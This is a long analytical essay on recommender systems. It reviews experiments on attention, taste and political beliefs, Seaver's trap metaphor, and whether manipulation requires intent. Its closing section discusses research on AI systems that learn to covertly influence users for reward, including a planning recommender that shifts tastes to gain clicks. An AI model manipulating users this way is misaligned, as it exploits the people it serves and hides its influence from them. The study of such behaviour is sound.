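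Companies could investigate this more easily than anyone else, because they already have two comparable groups of users when they test a long-horizon system against a myopic one. zdgroff proposed giving one group a recommender and the other none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. A company could do the same with its two test groups. The commenter with the simpler explanation objected that even a positive result wouldn't show why the software had behaved as it did. To find out, the commenter suggested making it choose between an item that many people would click on and a less popular one that made those who did click more partisan. A system that optimized only for the next click would pick the popular item.

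## How much do recommenders actually change tastes and attention?

Companies judge a new recommender mainly by how much people watch and whether they come back. Academics, sometimes working with the companies, have run experiments on real users that measure other outcomes as well. Four outcomes need to be distinguished: how long people spend on a service, what they consume there, what they still like when the recommender is gone, and what they believe. The evidence is good on time and consumption, limited on lasting taste, and mixed on beliefs.

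The size of recommenders' effect on tastes can't settle whether anyone intended it. A large effect could be planned, as some critics suspect, or accidental, as some theorists say. If the effect were very small, there would be little for either group to criticize or explain.

### Time

In the autumn of 2020, Meta and a team of academics replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting American users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that over the next three months, these users spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. Ranking therefore increased their time on Facebook by about a quarter compared with a newest-first feed.

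Some of that time went to competitors. Prithvi Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that time rose by 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, which is only roughly one and a half extra minutes a day on TikTok and four on YouTube. The volunteers were also unusually heavy users. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from the feed, participants whose feeds were unchanged spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Removing reshares reduced time by only about 5%, so most of the time that ranking adds must come from something other than reshares.

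A fifth of people's time is a lot for one component of an app. The result confirms that ranking helps Meta get the attention it was aiming for, but a company that only wanted to show people posts they would enjoy might have got the same result. The experiment also compared ranking with only one alternative, the date-ordered feed. That feed still scrolled endlessly, and showing the newest posts first may work poorly for someone with hundreds of friends.

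To judge the extra time, we'd want to know how much of it people wanted. Kleinberg's model of crisps and salad explains how a company could mistake unwanted viewing for wanted viewing, but doesn't estimate how much viewing is unwanted. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate this from an experiment they ran in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. They tracked the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

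The economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, and they tested for each separately. Habit formation means that using something more today makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means that people plan to use something less and then don't.

To test for habit, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. To test self-control, the economists gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they were unhappy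 with how much time they were spending on the apps.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also reports that people seemed to pay little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their own self-control problems.

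The 31% and Facebook's 21% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ranking explains most of the unwanted use. Allcott's experiment covered whole apps, including browsers, and changed nothing about their recommenders. Some of the 48 minutes may come from notifications, messages from friends or boredom, and people may be glad to have spent some of the time that ranking adds. The estimate also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps, since someone can value a service highly and still use it too much. The economists put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates of the benefit from individual platforms ranging from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

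The data are also old, and short videos have spread to every large platform since 2020. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about teenagers. When the economists reweighted their sample to resemble the American population, the estimated share of unwanted use rose.

A persistent habit fits YouTube's aim of becoming "a daily habit", but one would also expect people to form a habit around anything they enjoy and have on their phones. The economists point out that habits can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. Their experiment measures the habit but doesn't show who, if anyone, tried to create it.

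### What people watch and hear

Position alone has a strong effect on behaviour. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics forum and used published code to reconstruct the scores that ranked its posts. Moehring compared posts whose scores had just overtaken a rival's with posts whose scores had fallen just short, because good posts rise to the top and a simple comparison of the first and second posts would exaggerate the effect of position. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments.

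Moehring also modelled what would happen if Reddit personalised this feed to get as many comments as possible. People who usually comment on articles from credible publishers would continue to do so, while people who favour less credible publishers would see and comment on even more of their articles. A ranking that gave some weight to credibility could raise the share of the average user's comments that are on articles from credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points, but would reduce total comments by 2%. No real users saw either feed, so the estimates depend on the model of how people choose.

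Researchers have long asked whether streaming recommenders push everyone towards the same hits or spread them out among obscure titles. Early studies supported both views. In a music experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik and two colleagues found that showing people which songs were popular made the hits bigger. In the Spotify podcast experiment of 2020, personalised suggestions increased podcast listening by about 29% and made listening across the whole group about 6% more diverse, but they made each listener's own choice of podcasts about 11% less diverse. Either side could cite this result, because listeners became more different from one another while each listened to a narrower range.

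The largest recent experiment suggests that how much recommenders change tastes and attention depends on how good they are. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement that Netflix's engineers released during the test, such as new model designs and changes to how much plays, viewing time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings counted in training.

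The researchers sorted titles by how often people played them. They called the top 5% "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail", and everything between them the "middle tail". They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. If four films each have a quarter of the viewing, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. It rises to 0.52 if one film has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

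| Measure | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Nearly all the shift was from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues think a recommender defaults to hits when it can't predict what someone wants. A better recommender needs less data to predict that a viewer would prefer a moderately popular title, but obscure titles still have too few viewers to provide enough data. Concentration fell almost five times as much in what Netflix recommended as in what people played, so viewers didn't play everything that was recommended to them.

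These effects are small because the test measured two months of routine improvements, not the difference between having a recommender and having none. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to the main method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4%. The two months of improvements increased it by about a twentieth as much. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in showing that better recommendations spread viewing more widely.

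The experiment gives unusually good evidence of what the designers intended. Netflix's engineers were trying to increase engagement, which they use as a proxy for retention, and they succeeded. According to the researchers, none of the changes selected titles by popularity or aimed to increase plays of moderately popular ones. The same updates therefore produced both an intended increase in viewing hours and an unintended shift away from hits.

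Viewers also gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but a slightly smaller share of their plays received one. The researchers suspect that the improved recommender led people to watch extra titles they liked a little less than their usual choices. They model each viewer's preferences as fixed while the software gets better at identifying them. That assumption may well be right over 60 days, but they didn't test it.

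### What people like when the recommender is gone

None of this shows that anyone's tastes changed. To find out, researchers would have to measure what people like independently of what the service is currently showing them, ideally some time after the recommendations stop. They have done this far less often than they have counted clicks and hours of use, and mostly with small groups.

The best-known laboratory work, published in 2013, is by Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues. People watched a television programme or read jokes, and saw what they believed was a recommender's prediction of their rating. The researchers had sometimes raised or lowered the prediction. People's own ratings moved in the same direction, and larger distortions had larger effects. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so it didn't come only from having a number in mind. In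 later experiments by members of the same team, altered recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay for songs.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can influence a judgement made a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence that recommendations change taste, because someone who gives a joke four stars instead of three may not have enjoyed it more and may not want more jokes like it next week. The finding also bears on feedback loops. If people's ratings shift towards the system's predictions, engineers who check the predictions against those ratings will overestimate the system's accuracy.

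Two of the music exploration studies come closer to measuring lasting taste. The 110 people who received electronic music every day for 12 weeks became more open to listening to it and gave up some of their stereotypes about it. Liang and Willemsen had people explore a genre with a special tool in four sessions over six weeks, and found that their most-played tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to that genre. Because this listening took place outside the tool, it is better evidence of a new taste than what they played while using it. However, the participants had picked the genre themselves, so some might have moved towards it anyway.

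The Spotify podcast experiment provided similar, tentative evidence from a commercial service. Personalised suggestions also changed what people played in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. People may have developed a new taste, or they may only have learned that a programme existed and gone back for the next episode, as with the Ethiopian jazz.

Researchers have shown that recommendations can nudge stated preferences in a laboratory, and that people who set out to broaden their tastes can do it with some help. They haven't shown whether an ordinary commercial recommender changes what people want by a large amount. Critics who say that companies have deliberately remade our tastes and theorists who say it happened by accident are therefore both explaining an effect that nobody has yet measured well.

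### What people believe

Researchers have studied political opinions much more thoroughly than tastes. A recommender might change opinions too, and researchers can survey people about them after they have left the app.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues ran an experiment prompted by the fear that YouTube leads viewers to extreme politics. They trained automated accounts on the browsing records of real Americans. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched whatever that person had watched next, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations.

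The accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people did, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material. In another test, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar's suggestions looked like those for someone without a far-right history. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage further but made no difference to the sidebar.

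These results count against the idea that YouTube pushes people to the extremes, whether by design or by accident, but they have two important limits. First, YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content, so an account trained in 2023 can't show what happened before that change. Second, the real people had been using YouTube for years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the person and the automated accounts to the person's own preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. Automated accounts can't be used to test this because they have no opinions to change.

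Naijia Liu and colleagues tested directly whether recommendations change opinions in a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations, and found only limited effects on their policy views. The exposure was short, as the researchers acknowledge in the title.

Experiments on people's own feeds have had more varied results. Some measure affective polarisation, which means hostility towards supporters of the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an early version of a study that *Science* published in 2025, reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, a browser extension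 pushed those posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Ranked to date order | Three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Date order to ranked | Seven weeks | Policy views 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in affective polarisation |
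| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Ranked to date order | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Hostile posts moved down | One week | 2.1 points warmer to the other party |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Hostile posts added | One week | 2.5 points colder |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point shift they found to about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison makes the shift sound bigger than it is, because they surveyed people the day after the experiment and don't know how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already faded by then. The estimates are also imprecise, and the gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to four points. But three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers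 wanted.

People with calmer feeds also didn't spend significantly less time on X, though a larger experiment might find a small difference. Like the rise in engagement on X in Stray's experiment, this suggests that the platform can hold people's attention without the hostility.

The 2023 experiment on X tested the company's own ranking on 4,965 users over seven weeks. Among people who had been using the date-ordered feed, switching to the ranked one raised the share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from 33% to 41%, and the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 20% to 25%. These changes are substantial for such a short period.

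Elon Musk had owned X for less than a year, and the ranking's rightward lean may not have come from him, though he might have added to it. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016. The posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, and more of them came from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. A system that selects posts for engagement might well produce such a feed without anyone having considered the posts' politics, but a company that wanted to help conservatives could produce the same feed.

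### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from whether ranking was removed or introduced. The Facebook experiment removed it for people who had used it for years. On X, removing ranking also had no detectable effect on opinions, but introducing it did. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would continue to see in a date-ordered feed. They found that the date-ordered feeds of newly exposed users would contain 28% more posts from conservative activists than the feeds of people who had never switched.

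If this is right, experiments that switch ranking off will miss much of the effect it had while on. The persistence doesn't necessarily mean that people's wants changed permanently, because the accounts they followed kept supplying the same material. The two groups on X also differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the date-ordered feed, which took some effort to choose, and people who make that effort may react differently to a ranked feed.

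Short experiments also have trouble detecting slow changes. The Facebook study could rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. It surveyed people after about six weeks on average. By one measure, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 SD a year. Even if Facebook's ranking had caused the entire rise, and switching it off reversed the rise at the same speed, attitudes would have moved by only 0.003 SD in six weeks, a tenth of what the study could detect. The experiment therefore can't rule out that Facebook was the main cause, although there are other reasons to doubt it, including that the rise began decades before Facebook existed.

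All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and no one else's, so they don't measure any effect that ranking has on what people post, as Milli and colleagues point out. A volunteer switched to a chronological feed still sees posts that people wrote to suit everyone else's ranked feeds, such as the Polish party's negative ones. The emergent account relies heavily on creators adapting in this way, so a null result from individual users is weaker evidence against it than against the claim that a feed directly affects each reader.

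In the studies run with Meta, the company could change people's feeds on every device and record exactly how long they spent. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The researchers studying X needed no permission from the platform, but Gauthier's team had to rely largely on people's word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and Piccardi's could reorder posts only in a web browser. David Lazer, who worked on the Meta studies, drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from them, telling Fortune (2023) that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

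However, the ranking that Meta's partners studied wasn't quite Facebook's usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the 2020 election, while the experiment was running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that ranked feeds contained 41% less material from untrustworthy sources than date-ordered ones. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that such sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, and the two measures are comparable, feeds with the usual ranking would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy material than date-ordered ones, instead of 41% less.

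The criticism applies mainly to what people saw, and it doesn't show an effect on opinions, for which the result was null. It does show that Meta could make its feed more trustworthy within weeks when it wanted to. The changes were temporary, and Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who say the company withdrew them for the sake of growth.

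## What is captivation, and does it do away with the choice between design and accident?

Meta set targets for the time people spent on its apps, but nobody there seems to have planned the angry posts that followed its 2018 change to the ranking. Neither "design" nor "accident" describes the whole affair. Seaver, the anthropologist who studied Mike and the other makers of music recommenders, instead calls what recommenders do "captivation". He takes the makers' talk of hooking and capturing users literally and compares recommenders to animal traps.

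Anthropologists haven't written much about traps. *The anthropology of traps* (Corsín Jiménez and Nahum-Claudel, 2019) attributes this partly to the greater prestige of the chase. Seaver relies mainly on two writers who took traps seriously, one in 1900 and one in 1996.

### What the hunter has to know

In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, published a survey of Native American traps. He defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". As this definition implies, the animal sets off the trap itself. A falling log can crush a bear only if the bear crouches underneath and pulls the trigger. The hunter therefore has to study what the bear eats, what it likes and what its weaknesses are, and build the trap accordingly. Mason wrote that it was as though the hunter's thought were locked up in the trap's parts.

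The trap also fails unless the animal enters it of its own accord. *The Mirror Trap*, which discusses a mirrored box for catching grouse, uses this requirement to distinguish a trap from a weapon.

Willow's plan to play newcomers the hits has both elements, since it rests on an idea of what newcomers are like and fails if they close the app. Seaver compares the "stickiness" that web designers sought around 2000 to birdlime, a glue that hunters smear on a branch to catch whatever lands there. Willow's later playlists, which adjust to how often each person skips, are more like a trap built for one particular animal.

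### The chimpanzee and the thread

In 1988 a New York gallery displayed a rolled-up hunting net from Central Africa as if it were a contemporary sculpture. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the catalogue that the net was only a tool. In *Vogel's Net*, Gell (1996) disagreed and proposed an exhibition of traps.

Gell's main example is a bow rigged to shoot when an animal touches a cord. He calls it a model of the hunter because it senses the animal and shoots it while the hunter is away. A trap is also a model of the prey. One rat trap from Vanuatu offers the kind of narrow hole that rats like to explore. The trap brings hunter and prey together in what Gell calls a scenario, in which the animal suddenly causes its own death after a long wait.

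He retells a story that a singer in West Africa told the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. The singer had hunted with Pygmies, who had a special trap for chimpanzees because a chimpanzee with a problem stops to think. A thin thread catches the animal's arm. An antelope would bolt, but the chimpanzee pulls gently to see what will happen instead of breaking the thread, and a poisoned arrow falls on it.

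Gell calls this a "nexus of intentionalities", a place where several purposes meet. The hunters want meat, the chimpanzee wants to find out about the thread, and the trap depends on both. Gell thought that good artworks do something similar to people. The artist anticipates how a viewer will look and think, and the viewer stops in front of the work and stays, much as a user stays on an app.

### Between persuasion and force

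Nobody forced the chimpanzee to pull the thread, but it didn't have a fair choice either. "Captivation" used to mean holding either a body or a mind, and Seaver revives this broad sense, which covers both a caged bird and a visitor transfixed by a painting. He thinks B. J. Fogg and his critics, who argue over whether an app persuades people or coerces them, overlook the large area in between, where most such technology works.

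When autoplay starts the next episode and the viewer stays, for example, nobody has talked the viewer into staying or stopped them from leaving. The countdown and the cliffhanger together kept them watching, and there is little point in trying to class one as persuasion and the other as force.

This improves on an argument that depends entirely on whether the user could have said no, but it leaves open whether anyone planned the effect. One company could build a captivating app through years of careful design and another could build one by accident, and their users might be equally captivated. Seaver's article is mainly about freedom and coercion, so readers have to work out what it implies about design and accident. His second step, from traps to infrastructure, is the most useful part for this.

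### A trap in slow motion

By the time Seaver was writing, Netflix was personalising even the categories on the page and the artwork for each title, and recommenders could draw on browser histories and phone sensors. Seaver writes that "an infrastructure is a trap in slow motion". A listener can't easily avoid a recommender that makes up the whole service, in the way an animal can avoid a snare on a path.

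Seaver borrows the idea of a "landscape trap" from Corsín Jiménez and Nahum-Claudel. Hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes that steer animals towards their snares, and ancient hunters in northern Argentina left tools and traps across the desert for those who came after them. In such a landscape, the prey is effectively caught before it touches anything. Seaver says that people caught this slowly are enclosed and known, but also hosted, because the same setting gives them things to do and the means to do them.

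Traps can also collect data. In *Spider web anthropologies*, Corsín Jiménez gives the example of experimental huts in Tanzania, which researchers build from mud and thatch to resemble village houses. Volunteers sleep inside, and the mosquitoes trapped in the huts provide data about malaria. Recommenders similarly collect data on the users whose attention they hold.

Seaver adds that the makers are caught as well. Start-ups display their daily user numbers on office screens because investors judge them by those numbers, and retention is easy to measure from the logs. An engineer who would rather measure something else has to persuade people whose money depends on the existing figures. Nahum-Claudel (2019), in *From mastery to subjection*, describes something similar among the Enawenê-nawê of Amazonia, who dam rivers to catch fish. The men begin as engineers in command of a structure, but over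 about two months of tending the traps, they subject their bodies, minds and social lives to what the traps require.

Seaver extends the argument to the industry's critics. Tristan Harris, Fogg's former trainee, co-founded Time Well Spent, an organisation that aimed to "reclaim our minds from being hijacked by technology". In Seaver's view, such critics blame the companies' incentives but do not challenge the behaviourism. They still see people as creatures of habit whom a skilled designer can control, and they offer the same skills as the cure, as Eyal and Fogg now do.

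Seaver has a point, since a reminder to take a break uses one behavioural technique to counter another. But sharing a premise with an opponent is only a mistake if the premise is false. Allcott and colleagues found good evidence that people form habits around their phones. Unlike pigeons in a cage, most of their participants also chose to limit their own use when they had a tool for it. A critic can therefore believe that people form habits without believing that habit explains everything they do. Seaver also suggests that critics who imagine an escape from behavioural design are already trapped in its way of thinking, but this is hard to answer only because it leaves them no way to disagree.

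He doesn't think anyone can live outside all traps, so he proposes that people take them over and use them for other ends. He doesn't say what this would look like. One possibility is an influence path whose target the listener has chosen.

### One hare or another

A hunter who sets a snare on a path that hares use intends to catch a hare, but not the particular hare he ends up catching. Netflix's engineers similarly intended more viewing, but not the accompanying shift from hits to moderately popular titles. Facebook intended more comments in 2018, and publishers and political parties then worked out which posts would attract them. Seaver calls recommenders "tangles of agency and anticipation", which fits the Facebook case because the result depended on the company's objective, the software's predictions and the responses of thousands of outsiders.

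So people can design a kind of effect without planning its details. We still have to choose between design and accident, but separately for each effect, and we have to say how specifically we are describing it. Bratman's test helps us choose. A hunter who finds a neighbour's dog in the snare and moves the snare wasn't trying to catch dogs. A hunter who finds a fox, sells the fur and leaves the snare in place because foxes are profitable has started trapping foxes on purpose.

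Recommenders fit the theory badly in one respect. Mason and Gell describe hunters who put their own knowledge of the animal into the trap, and Gell thought a stranger could work out some of the prey's habits by looking at the trap. But the engineers Seaver met had no theory of taste to build into their software. It learns from records of what listeners do, so it is more like a trap that changes its own bait. The spread of quarrels on Facebook was evidence of what made users reply, but not of what anyone at the company believed about users. An outsider might infer from such a feed what the company was trying to increase, but not that anyone had chosen quarrels to increase it.

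The Chinese sleep reminders are a harder case. The campaign was meant to send people to bed but kept them up, so nobody planned even this kind of effect. The recommender that prolonged the effect, though, was presumably still tuned to keep people watching.

The theory is also much better suited to attention than to taste. Traps exploit preferences that animals already have, such as the rat's liking for narrow holes. Slow traps are a more promising way to explain taste, because people who spend years in one setting may form their tastes there. But Seaver offers no evidence that they do, and if everyone lives in some such setting, researchers have no unaffected comparison group. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem when they chose a baseline.

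### What a system does

Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics, avoided the question of intent more directly with his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. On this view, we infer an organisation's purpose from its results instead of its stated aims, so we needn't ask what Mark Zuckerberg had in mind in 2018. If the ranking spread divisive posts year after year, then spreading them was part of its purpose.

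Beer's maxim is a useful corrective because good intentions are easy to announce. It works best for effects that a company has measured and kept. Taken literally, however, it makes every effect a purpose. The purpose of the sleep campaign would be to keep people awake, and one purpose of Netflix's updates would be to make the biggest hits slightly less dominant. Limiting the maxim to what a system does consistently would exclude the sleep campaign, which lasted a week, but not necessarily the shift away from hits, which may well be consistent even though it was unintended.

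The maxim also gives us no way to distinguish two companies whose feeds are equally full of angry posts when one is trying to fix the problem and the other is blocking a fix. Seaver's approach lets us tell them apart because it involves establishing who intended what. This takes more effort and usually requires some documents.

### Snares and pitcher plants

A trap normally has a hunter who wants the catch, so someone who calls a recommender a trap may already have assumed the intention they set out to find. Gell's essay supports this objection. He writes that it is "not really the case that the trap is clever or deceitful", because the hunter is the one who knows the animal's habits. He also says that trapping sets the hunter above the victim more decisively than the chase does.

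Seaver can answer that the makers introduced the idea of a hunter themselves when they talked about hooking people. That is a good reply for attention, and Meta's targets for time spent support it, but it doesn't help with taste, because the court records contain no plan to change what users like. Calling a recommender a trap doesn't show that there was such a plan, since some traps have no hunter. Patelli, in *Traps*, gives the example of pitcher plants, which lure insects though nobody designed them. Even if a recommender is a trap, we still have to find out whether a given effect came about more by design, as with a snare, or more by accident, as with a pitcher plant.

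Spreading intention among many parties could also excuse the people in charge. Patelli observes that once the designer has left, the surroundings seem to "do the work", which displaces responsibility. A company could exploit this by saying that its users are caught by the feed, its engineers by the metrics and its executives by the investors. This has some truth for a start-up that needs its next round of funding, but it is much less convincing for Meta, where Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the votes. Managers there also had a choice about break reminders, and they refused to turn them on by default.

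The best reply is that people can share in an outcome unequally. Patelli notes that prey sometimes learn to steal the bait, but that power remains plainly unequal. Landowners used to rig shotguns to tripwires to deter poachers, and it would be odd to blame the wire rather than the landowner. But Seaver's article barely addresses how large each party's share is. *Tailors of taste* similarly criticizes him for neglecting the economics of the industry.

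The anthropologist Tim Ingold objects more generally to dividing agency among things. He wrote a fable in which an ant argues with a spider. Bråten explains in *Ant, Spider and DNA* that the ant speaks for Bruno Latour's actor-network theory and the spider for Ingold. In a passage quoted in *tim ingold the liveliness of the living* (2011), Ingold says that a fish swims only as a fish in water. He says theorists who have cut the world into separate objects can't bring it back to life by sprinkling a "magical dust" of agency over the pieces. He wasn't discussing recommenders, but his criticism would apply to any account that just gives makers, software and users a portion of agency each. It applies less to Seaver when he follows a process over time, as he does with Willow's listeners from their first week onwards.

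### Reindeer

A more obvious difference is that a bear gets nothing from the log that kills it, whereas a listener gets music. In a passage of his book that Pleasants quotes, Seaver addresses this by calling recommenders a form of "pastoral enclosure" and comparing their makers to reindeer herders, who want to "keep them around and grow their numbers". Herding fits a subscription service much better than a deadfall does. It also explains how people like Ellie, the data gardener at Whisper, could care sincerely about listeners while working for a company that needed to retain them.

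The older promise to rescue listeners from too much music was similarly mixed. Sag (2024), in *Book Review*, reads Seaver as arguing that this promise justified systems that constrained people's choices as well as helping them. But the reply gives up much of the original comparison. Mason's traps depend on the animal's ignorance, while subscribers know roughly what they have joined and can cancel. A benefit to the herd also doesn't show that the herder acts for the herd's sake, and the reindeer's interests eventually diverge from the herder's.

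### What would count against it?

Almost anything a platform does could count as captivation. Angry and calm feeds may both hold people, and if people leave, we can say that the trap was badly made. Seaver could fairly reply that he was offering an interpretation. He first presented the idea in 2015 as a "conversational provocation", in response to Kate Crawford's suggestion that critics of algorithms lacked good metaphors.

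Still, researchers could test some of his claims. If metrics and investors constrain the makers, then hiring kinder engineers should have little effect, while changing the metric should have a large one. YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 fits this, since views fell at once and no change of staff explains the drop. But YouTube's managers chose the new metric themselves, so the makers were still free enough to replace the old one.

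Seaver also thinks the companies' incentives don't fully explain the behaviourism. If he is right, even engineers at a public broadcaster, such as the one Pöchhacker studied in Germany, should end up counting return visits. The surveys that YouTube and Facebook introduced are some evidence against him, because a company that trusted only behaviour wouldn't ask people what they thought. But YouTube uses the answers to decide which minutes of watch time to count.

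## Does it matter for blame and law whether the effects were intended?

People are often to blame for harm they didn't intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is still to blame, despite only wanting to read the message. But intention makes some acts worse, and some accusations seem to fit only people who acted on purpose. Manipulation, which critics of recommenders allege freely, may be one of them.

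### Does manipulation have to be deliberate?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think intent matters. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), they define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An advertiser who works out when a teenager feels worthless, and picks that moment to sell her make-up, is manipulating her. If software showed her the same advertisement at that moment by coincidence, she might be just as badly off, but on this view nobody would have manipulated her.

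The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a less demanding standard for manipulation in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He argues that manipulators want someone to do something and use whatever method works, without caring whether it shows that person any reason to do it. An honest persuader chooses a method because it shows those reasons. Manipulators needn't hide anything or have a particular weakness in mind.

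Suppose a company tests two notifications and keeps the one that brings more people back to the app, without asking why it did better. To call this manipulation, Susser would need evidence that someone meant to exploit a weakness, while Klenk would need only evidence of the company's indifference, which is easier to find.

Klenk's account may be too broad. A baker who props the door open so that the smell reaches the street wants customers, and has probably never asked whether a smell is a reason to buy bread. Klenk could reply that passers-by learn something true from the smell, and that a supermarket spraying an artificial version would be a better candidate for blame. Many recommendations are like the real bread, since a listener who comes back for more songs they love has a good reason to do so.

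His account still requires an aim. Meta aimed to increase visits, so it could be guilty of manipulating people's attention if it didn't care why they came. If nobody at a music service aims to change listeners' tastes, a gradual drift towards jazz isn't manipulation by either definition, and is at most a by-product of manipulating attention.

### Can an algorithm intend anything?

Both definitions assume a human manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for one that would also cover software that learns to influence people without anyone having asked for it. They draw four tests from earlier work:

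| Test | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing people raise the system's score in training? | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | Does the system act on it reliably, as if it were planning to? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Few people understand recommenders, so most systems might count as covert |
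| Harm | Are people worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Someone has to choose the comparison and decide what counts as harm |

Borrowing from Bratman, they count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. They don't mean that software has a mind, and they insist that designers stay responsible for what it does.

Hal Ashton, one of the co-authors, has a more concrete definition of intent, based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The planning system in the ten-day example meets most of these conditions. It could have shown A, but it showed B from the first day because B's click rate would rise, which gains it two expected clicks. It can observe the clicks, but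 not the change in taste behind them.

Foresight is the hardest thing to establish. If the engineers gave the system an explicit model of how users respond, they could look up what it predicted. Software that learns purely by trial and error may store only how much reward each recommendation tends to bring. Researchers led by Zachary Kenton propose changing how the world responds to a system and checking whether its behaviour adapts. This test doesn't require finding predictions inside the software, but only the company could easily run it on a commercial recommender.

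Ashton's definition is also broader than Bratman's if we apply it to people. The managers of the invented video service who read a memo about padded videos could change the objective, can see the padding continue, and sell more advertisements because of it. If they leave the padding alone only because fixing it would be a nuisance, they intend it on Ashton's definition but not on Bratman's.

Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation causes a different problem, because accidents could then count. A recommender that occasionally tries random items might show a depressed viewer a harmful video. The viewer wouldn't know why it appeared, and it might be the kind of video the objective rewards. Carroll and colleagues think this still looks like an accident, because the system doesn't do it consistently. They also cite a compromise from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which a manipulator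 must intend some aim but need only be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that tries to increase visits without much regard for how it does so fits that description fairly well.

### What people want to want

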